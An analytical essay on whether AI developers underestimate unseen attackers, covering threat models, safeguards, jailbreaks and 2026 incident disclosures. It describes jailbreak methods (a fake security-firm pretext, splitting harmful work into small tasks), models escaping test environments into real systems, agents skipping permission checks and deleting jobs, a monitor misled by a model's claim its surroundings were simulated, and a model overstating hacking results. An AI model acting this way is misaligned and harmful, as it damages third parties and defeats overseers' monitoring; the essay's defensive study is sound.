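# Do AI developers underestimate attackers they cannot see?

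## What does it mean to know your safeguards better than your attackers?

Public models from AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can write software, explain laboratory methods and find flaws in computer systems. Some people want to use those abilities to do harm, so developers put up defences against them. To judge whether the defences are good enough, a developer has to know how they perform and who will attack them. It can study its own defences every day, but it learns about attackers mostly from those who get caught, publish their methods or are paid to report them. Risk estimates built on such uneven knowledge could be too low.

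### Misuse and theft

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, distinguishes two ways an attacker can reach a model's dangerous abilities. Unauthorized use means getting the model, through its normal interface, to help with something its developer forbids. Unauthorized access means taking the model itself, by breaking into the developer's systems or recruiting someone who works there.

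A thief mainly wants the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains that training is the expensive part. Reports put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million, while RAND estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). A thief with the weights can therefore use the model cheaply, without the developer seeing or restricting what they do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, can do the same.

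### The terms

A threat model describes who might attack, with what skill and resources, how, and why. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to write down the attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the tasks in that chain where the model would help. One ability may need several threat models, since a criminal gang and a government would use automated discovery of software flaws for different purposes.

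A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* uses the word for technical measures that developers take. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a typical set for an AI assistant. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests and uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new accounts. It also monitors use over time for patterns that no single request would reveal. To protect the model's weights from theft, it uses computer security and limits who can access them. *An Approach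 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its strategy, treats these security measures separately from the ones that govern ordinary use.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or using a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Clymer and colleagues define "universal" more strictly, requiring that the method be trivial to apply and that the answers be as good as those of a model with no safeguards. Somebody with a narrow jailbreak has to start again at the next blocked request. A universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort to find, but a novice can then copy it from a website, so the attacker's own skill may matter less than the skill of whoever shared the method.

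Developers try to find such holes before attackers do by using red teams, which are people or programs asked to attack a system to show its owner where it fails. Bug bounties also pay outsiders for the holes they report. The most useful result of this work is an estimate of how much time, money or skill an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of causing harm compared with not having the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that uplift is usually measured by giving one group of people the model and another group only a resource such as the internet, then comparing how they do on the same task. A jailbreak that yields nothing beyond what a search engine offers gives no uplift, even if it is embarrassing. A developer may use this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument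 that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues sketch a safety case that covers only attacks by novices.

### What a developer can measure and what it has to guess

A developer has a lot of data about its own safeguards. It can count how often a classifier blocks a known kind of attack and how often it mistakenly blocks an innocent request. It keeps logs, and it knows how many hours its red team spent and how many forbidden answers the team obtained. These numbers can be precise. For example, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and found that it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

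That figure describes one technique that somebody had disclosed, so it carries little information about techniques that nobody has disclosed. Most measurements of safeguards have this limit, because a safeguard's strength depends on who is attacking it. Shah and colleagues, writing about red teams, call it naive to argue that if a developer's own staff cannot get harmful help out of a model, an outsider cannot either, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. They propose giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version to attack.

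How large an advantage a developer needs depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are, how much money they have, how long they will keep trying and which methods they have kept secret. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) call attackers' skills, resources and intentions "difficult to ascertain" in *The PPOu Framework*, which uses them, among other factors, to judge how likely a given misuse is. Imitating attackers in a test is also hard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that an organisation may lack a real attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that a fully realistic imitation could itself be dangerous or unethical.

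Clymer and colleagues combine knowledge of safeguards and attackers in a single estimate. In their model, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, times the damage a success would do, times the chance of success, averaged over how long attackers persist. The red team measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards, and tests of the AI model's abilities help estimate the chance of success. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' persistence and their chance of succeeding without AI. Because these quantities multiply, a tenfold error in the number of attempts produces a tenfold error in the expected harm, however carefully the red team is timed.

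### From a lone amateur to a state service

"Attackers" covers people with almost nothing in common. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then drew up a five-category scale of attackers' operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research know-how. Each row of the table gives roughly the most that an operation in that category can draw on.

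| Category | People | Time | Budget | Who typically belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with access | Several months | $1 million | Known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
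| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, and the methods change as well. RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal model weights and asked its experts how feasible each was for each category. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. A company could therefore defend itself well against every criminal it has encountered without ever having faced those eight.

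The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, than about the weaker ones, so the strongest seem to be the least understood. For example, the experts disagreed sharply over who has a ready supply of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know of.

The scale suits theft better than misuse. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the relevant field. Such a person may have more money than an OC2 attacker but less skill than an OC1 attacker. Expertise in biology or chemistry may also matter for misuse, and a scale built on hacking does not capture it.

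### Three claims in one

The suspicion that developers underestimate unseen attackers contains three separate claims:

1. Developers know their safeguards well.
2. Developers know their attackers poorly.
3. The gap between the two pushes their risk estimates too low.

The first two do not entail the last. Not knowing something widens the range of an estimate, but estimates tend to be too low only if there is a bias, some reason why the errors fall more often on the low side.

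In an invented example, a red team needs 100 hours to get past a safeguard, and the developer's best guess is that attackers give up after 40. If the developer treats 40 as a fact, it concludes that nobody gets through. If it instead thinks an attacker is equally likely to give up after 10, 40 or 160 hours, the median is still 40, but it should expect one attacker in three to succeed. Accounting for uncertainty makes the risk look higher in this case. If the best guess had been 160 hours, it would have made the risk look lower, because some attackers would quit before reaching 100. A developer that uses only its best guess can therefore err in either direction, but if it believes the safeguard is strong, it will tend to underestimate the risk.

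There are reasons to expect developers' estimates of attackers to be too low. The most direct comes from RAND, which argues that an analysis based only on detected operations "would systematically underestimate" how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. Many of the national security experts its researchers interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, and it concerns intrusions by states rather than misuse by lone chatbot users. Goldstein and Sastry, however, see a similar selection effect in misuse, because the people responsible also try to keep it secret. According to RAND, analysts also often overestimate the cost of an attack because they include the cost of developing it from scratch, when a state that already owns the tools pays only to use them again. Finally, Goldstein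 and Sastry warn that employees who believe their employer wants to ship a product may play down risks or leave new ones untested.

Developers can also overestimate the threat. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that cheap early tests can suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests fail to confirm, and that attackers may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model. Experts who do not know a number may choose a pessimistic one to be safe. Clymer and colleagues recommend such conservative choices, but fear that too many of them amount to "crying wolf". A developer can also leave its estimate unchanged and make the safeguard more cautious. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this safety margin much wider than for any earlier launch, which frustrated customers. Whether the margin is wide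 enough depends on attackers Anthropic cannot count, but the company plainly did not take its ignorance as a sign that all was well.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. To learn whether developers know their safeguards, one would compare results from before a model's release with what happens afterwards, and see how often outsiders find failures that the company's testers missed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute already doubts that developers know their safeguards well, since it describes safeguards as often brittle and the methods for evaluating them as nascent. To learn whether developers are ignorant of their attackers, one would look at how long intruders stay hidden, how often a company hears of them from somebody else, and how widely experts disagree about what they can do.

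Bias is harder to establish, because it requires comparing a series of estimates with outcomes. Developers are biased if their safeguards mostly fail sooner and with fewer resources than they predicted, or mostly hold out longer, and merely uncertain if both happen about equally often. Experiments on judgement can test for bias by asking people questions whose answers the experimenter knows. For real models, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to compare their past risk assessments with the actual effects of comparable models. Even a careful record of these comparisons can miss errors, because if nobody detects an attack or traces it to the model, a prediction that nothing would happen is recorded as correct.

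## How well do developers know their own safeguards?

A developer can know three things about a safeguard: its design (what the parts are and what each should block), its coverage (whether it runs on every route to the model), and its behavior on inputs that nobody has tried yet. A company that builds its own classifier almost certainly knows the design. But in 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had been wrong about coverage for months at a time, and that its tests had left out the kind of situation in which its models later did harm.

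### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic had described its design long before the failure. Its October 2024 plans set out four layers of defence: access controls, classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and closing new jailbreaks. Each layer was meant to catch some of what the earlier ones missed. In 2025 Anthropic added that some users could reach models without the classifiers, and that it vetted those users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and how it handled information security.

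In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that a much larger group, the contractors on its human feedback platforms, had also been using its models without the biological-weapons classifiers. These contractors converse with the models and judge the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any of the platforms' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

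The cause was a software flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use, but that traffic from the platforms also carried. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from logging what they would have flagged, so nothing suspicious reached a reviewer. Layers of defence multiply each other's strength only if they fail independently. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten would then together miss one in a hundred, but they miss everything if a single setting switches both off.

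Anthropic had not vetted the contractors by hand either. It left that to the outside vendors that employed them. Many of these vendors lacked screening that could stop even the attackers in Anthropic's threat model for already known weapons. Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have been hired by one of them before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed during the eleven months. Of the 1,197 transcripts Sonnet 5 marked as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse, because staff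 had no particular reason to read transcripts it had not marked.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks, as the security blog ai.rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less sure in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He argues that somebody stuck on one step might get past it with a single conversation.

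The episode also led Anthropic to raise an earlier risk estimate. In a February risk report, published while the classifiers were still off, it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the rating should have been low rather than very low, and admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also writes that "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

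Anthropic had already learned of a gap in its safeguards on the same platforms. It was unaware of the problem until April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

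A gap in coverage also makes a red team's measurements less reliable. In an invented example, a red team needs 100 hours to get past the classifiers, but getting hired by a careless vendor takes 20. An attacker who knows both routes will take the faster one, so evasion really takes 20 hours. If the developer has estimated the known routes correctly, overlooking another can only make its estimate of the effort required too high. Developers' ignorance of their own defences is therefore a reason to expect their risk estimates to be too low. The gap matters less if attackers don't know about it either, and Anthropic found no sign that any had noticed this one. Still, Mowshowitz thinks that if somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than a jailbreak.

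### Tests that reached the internet

Anthropic was also wrong about how well its own tests were isolated. It measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models do this without the usual cyber safeguards, since the aim is to find out what they are capable of, so protecting everyone else depends on the isolation of the test environment. A developer can misjudge that isolation just as it can misjudge a safeguard against misuse, even though nobody in these tests is trying to misuse the model.

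On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a zero-day vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own tests. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into an outside organisation's real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew this. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed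 anything.

This first review was incomplete. Anthropic explained in September that it had scanned the transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and that it had relied on a search by AI agents for speed. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that were also online. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident from January, although the company had said in July that the earliest incidents were in April.

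Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as before. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic would have had far less to search if it had known which of its test environments were online.

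*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that Anthropic began in April, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic writes, especially those that outside partners ran. For those, it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

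Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company also had gaps. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

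On the other hand, Anthropic sometimes knows the weaknesses in its safeguards better than outsiders do. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones, all less severe than those the company already knew about.

Different teams within a company may also know different things. US congressman Greg Casar points out that, by OpenAI's own account, in late May one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation, but nobody passed on how much it mattered. Casar twice asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. He says Anthropic's reply to his first letter did not address the question.

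### Inputs nobody has tried

Even if a classifier really is running everywhere, its developer can test it on only a small fraction of possible texts. The developer can see how the classifier responds to any given text, but to choose the right ones to test, the developer has to guess what attackers will write.

The share of attacks that a classifier blocks therefore depends on both the classifier and the attackers. Suppose a classifier fails only on requests written in a certain obscure cipher. It will block every attack if no attacker thinks of the cipher, but hardly any if a popular website recommends using it. The developer cannot learn which will happen by inspecting the classifier. A developer that has not thought of the cipher will not even know that the block rate depends on whether attackers use it.

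Part of what a developer does not know about its safeguards is also something it does not know about its attackers. When it learns of a new jailbreak from somebody who used it, it learns about both attackers and its own classifier. Anthropic still seems to need such lessons from outside, since it has set a goal of having an internal red team that finds potential jailbreaks better than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Developers know their safeguards less well than the precise block rates suggest, so the gap between their knowledge of safeguards and their knowledge of attackers is smaller than it looks.

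Whether developers know where their safeguards are running depends partly on which attackers they imagine. Anthropic could have checked at any time whether the classifiers were running on its human feedback platforms, but to see why it should, it had to imagine an attacker who applies for a job with a vendor. The February report left the platforms out, which seems as much a failure to imagine such an attacker as a failure to check a setting.

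Some untested inputs, however, have nothing to do with attackers. Anthropic writes that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. A model given such an exercise might keep looking for a solution outside that scope, as happened in the incidents. No attacker was needed for this to go wrong, and Anthropic could have built such an exercise beforehand. It has since added one to its tests and expects that other gaps remain.

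Anthropic also replayed the incidents to see whether its newer defences would have caught them. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents from the July report. But a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious software package. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Although Anthropic knew how it had built the monitor, it needed the transcript of a real failure to discover this weakness.

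### What a developer can find by looking

There is still a good argument for the asymmetry. Anthropic found most of these faults in its own reviews or with help from testers it had given access, and developers can rarely discover attackers' methods this way. When Anthropic wanted to know whether other tests had gone wrong, it could search 481 million transcripts. It has no such archive of what attackers are planning, or of the techniques they have tried on other companies' models and kept to themselves. Its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes operations that Anthropic identified and disrupted, and contains little about any it missed.

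The reply is right about what a developer can find out once it knows what to ask, but less convincing about what the developer knows before then. Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The fourth incident surfaced because METR needed transcripts. Contractors were using a stolen key until an outsider reported it, and the unmonitored agents might have gone unnoticed if one of them had not deleted other people's work. In each case, Anthropic had access to the evidence, but someone or something else prompted it to look.

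It is also hard to say how common such faults are, because the public hears only about those that a developer finds and discloses. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Anthropic's openness makes it look worse than companies that have said less. Mowshowitz calls some of the mistakes stupid, but he had expected other mistakes at least as bad.

A developer can search afterwards only if it has kept records. Anthropic could examine the eleven months without classifiers because it had retained the transcripts, even though the flag had stopped the classifiers' own logs. But some customers have arrangements under which Anthropic retains nothing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. That is still much shorter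 than the eleven months the classifiers were off.

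## What do developers see of the people who misuse their models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat-intelligence reports, which collect evidence about who is attacking, how and why. These reports show that a developer can learn a lot about a particular attacker. For example, Anthropic learned that two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing undergraduates, and that one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. But a developer can learn such things only after somebody notices the attacker, and each way of noticing works better on some attackers than on others.

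### How misuse comes to light

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the team that enforces the company's rules, partners who share intelligence, and public information.

Some leads come from classifiers. Those that block requests have to be fast, because a user is waiting for the answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards, which can reveal jailbreaks in use. A blocked request can also prompt a wider investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The work was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to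 Claude from countries where the company offers no service.

Classifiers are weaker against people who ask for harmless-looking pieces of a harmful project. One Iranian actor was building software to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent once the actor split the work into smaller tasks. A Russian procurement manager evading European export controls mostly asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Classifiers also let through requests on subjects they were not built to block. Two researchers in state-supported programmes worked on toxins largely unimpeded, because the biological classifier is meant to keep known weapons away from novices. Anthropic eventually banned them for using Claude from an unsupported region.

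Developers also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, such as shared infrastructure or signs of resold access. Attackers respond by making these patterns harder to detect. Someone in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys, so the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its activity did not reflect any one person's behaviour. The chikungunya platform hid its content by using a service under which Anthropic retained no data.

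Tips from outsiders make up for some of this. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report this way. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner pointed the company to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Journalists and rival companies are much more likely to see propaganda, which has to reach an audience, than to see somebody designing a weapon.

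Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked API keys. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) gives an idea of what such firms find. The firm's researchers continuously observed people discussing alleged jailbreaks, some of them for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. This method finds people who boast, ask for help or have something to sell, but it misses anyone who discovers a jailbreak and tells nobody.

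Counting black-market offers can also make the threat look larger than it is, because criminals lie to each other. Anthropic found one group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

### Who gets caught

The people in the September report include suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and political activists. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters collective broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The French-speaking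 hacktivist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

These cases blur the categories that threat models rely on. RAND's scale, for example, ties the methods attackers can use to their people, time and money. Anthropic now says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. It had already reached a similar conclusion from a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of that study, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic found that high-risk actors differed from low-risk ones in how they organised AI agents rather than in technical skill. A developer that estimates attackers' abilities from last year's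 cases may therefore underestimate what the same people can do this year.

OpenAI's cases lean more towards deception. The February 2026 edition of its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* covers romance scams, other frauds and covert influence campaigns, including a Chinese one.

Google sees more than the use of its own model because its security business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins for victims. Investigators examining a victim's computers may find traces of AI tools from any supplier. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations as well as on activity in Gemini. In May 2026, Google reported the first case of an attacker holding a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented that.

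*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises Google's September report, which describes attackers who broke into a cloud system and stole credentials on a mass scale in under six hours. An AI coding chatbot planned, built and ran most of the attack. In November Google described attackers using frameworks of several autonomous agents and said this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

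None of these collections is a representative sample of attackers. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, and it can choose only from the cases it detects. Careless attackers are probably easier to detect. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, then repeatedly named their locations and employers in conversation with Claude. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of their own server. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic says that openly malicious actors are often not very sophisticated, since more capable ones make their requests look beneficial.

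Still, developers do catch some skilled attackers. Anthropic watched the Russian group at work in detail, and if Anthropic's attribution is right, the group belongs to one of the more capable espionage services. A developer can also learn things that governments have trouble finding out. One of the toxin researchers deliberately kept the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports, but had to tell Claude more to get help. Developers therefore know a few of their attackers in detail but have little idea how many others there are.

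Anthropic's findings show how much the number of known cases depends on how hard a developer looks. It published five biological cases, but when it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some could also have had a harmful use.

### How long misuse lasts

To judge how well detection works, one would want to know how long attackers used a model before the developer noticed. Anthropic gives only partial information about this. Criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and the hacktivist's campaign used stolen keys for a month. A researcher working on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, although the classifiers kept that work on Anthropic's weakest models.

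In another case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network apparently ran for at least eleven more weeks. By the end, it had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because hardly any real readers had engaged with the articles.

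Even a complete list of such durations would be misleading, because it would leave out everyone still undetected. If many of them have been active for a long time, the average for those caught will be too short. A ban does not necessarily end the activity. After Anthropic removed the chikungunya platform's accounts, the platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

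### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic disclosed its best-known case in November 2025. It said that in mid-September it had noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. The group had roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

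The operators used a simple jailbreak. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and gave it the attack in pieces that looked like routine technical work. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to AI CERTs, a certification company that summarised the case. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions.

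Anthropic acknowledged that the pretence had hidden the group long enough for it to launch its campaign. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent. An attacker who used the same pretence slowly, against one target, would have produced a much weaker signal.

Security researchers criticised the report, mostly for what it left out. Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same attacker. He also said the techniques were off the shelf. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users do. AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did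 not work, which gave the sceptics some support.

The critics' point also applies to threat intelligence in general. Only Anthropic had access to the conversations, so outsiders could not judge whether it had exaggerated the attackers' abilities. A company that sells AI for cyber defence may also benefit from alarming stories. If reports like this one exaggerate what attackers can do, they raise risk estimates, which counteracts any tendency to underestimate attackers.

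Later evidence makes the general picture more credible but does not confirm the details of the 2025 case. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for many of its cases. In July, Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods, hijacking hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. Anthropic also says that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted the way of working it first saw in the 2025 campaign, partly because anyone can download software that reproduces much of it.

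### Work on other companies' models

Many attackers use more than one AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. OpenAI's October 2025 report of the same name described a probable Russian influence operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video generators. In such a case, OpenAI can see the prompts but not the videos, and the company whose model makes the videos may see nothing suspicious about the prompts.

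Better safeguards can make misuse harder for developers to see. The operator of the chikungunya platform built software that sent biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would have refused them. Before each release of the software, a test checked that no such question reached Claude. Anthropic discovered this because the operator had used Claude to write much of the code. If the operator had written it by hand, Anthropic might have seen only a fall in biological requests, and could have taken it as a sign that its safeguards were deterring people.

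Developers see even less of what happens on open-weight models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further engineering help but not the surveillance. Weapons developers in Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Anthropic knows about both projects only because their builders used Claude. If they had used an open-weight model from the beginning, Anthropic would have had no record of them.

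Anthropic can reasonably leave harm done entirely with another company's model out of its estimate of its own risk, because that harm is not a failure of Anthropic's safeguards. But an attacker may practise on an open-weight model first and come to Claude later with well-tested tools. Anthropic would then face a much more capable attacker than it expected from its records.

### Attackers who wait

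For its September report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training on its answers. The stronger safeguards on these models may have prevented other misuse. As some evidence of this, people at the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities and switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. Another possible reason is that Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers. But Anthropic would also have found no other misuse if attackers had got past the safeguards unnoticed, or if they already had a method and were saving it.

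A blog post from July 2026, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, uses a small mathematical model to work out when it makes sense for an attacker to save a jailbreak for later. It assumes that once the attacker uses the jailbreak, the developer will notice and fix it. The attacker can gain something by using it now, or wait and try it on a more capable model. But by then the developer may have improved its classifiers, someone else may have reported the same jailbreak, or it may not work on the new model.

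Suppose that the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months, and that the capability of models doubles every τ months. Each doubling adds one unit of value to a successful misuse, so a jailbreak worth 1 today would be worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two, if it still works. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

At any moment, one more month of waiting costs the attacker a fraction of about ln 2/h of the expected value, and gains a fraction of about 1/(τ + Δ). The gain shrinks as the wait gets longer, while the cost stays the same. The best moment to use the jailbreak is when the two are equal, which gives a delay of

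Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ).

The post sets τ to 4.3 months, its figure for the doubling time of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on METR's measurements. With that value, waiting is worthwhile only if h is more than about 3 months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best delay | Chance that it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
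| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

Hoarding looks less attractive from the last column than from the delays alone. With a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits for the ideal moment gains only about 20% on average and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, so few criminals would find waiting worth the trouble.

The model also assumes that the attacker is patient and certain to be around later, but they may get arrested, run out of money or lose interest. If the chance that they are still active halves every six months, and the jailbreak also has a six-month half-life, the combined half-life is three months and the best delay drops from 4.4 months to less than a day. State agencies may be able to plan years ahead, but the criminals in Anthropic's reports act quickly. When ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's AI keys, they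 immediately switched their attacks to those keys. This evidence is limited, though, because an attacker who was waiting would not have appeared in the report.

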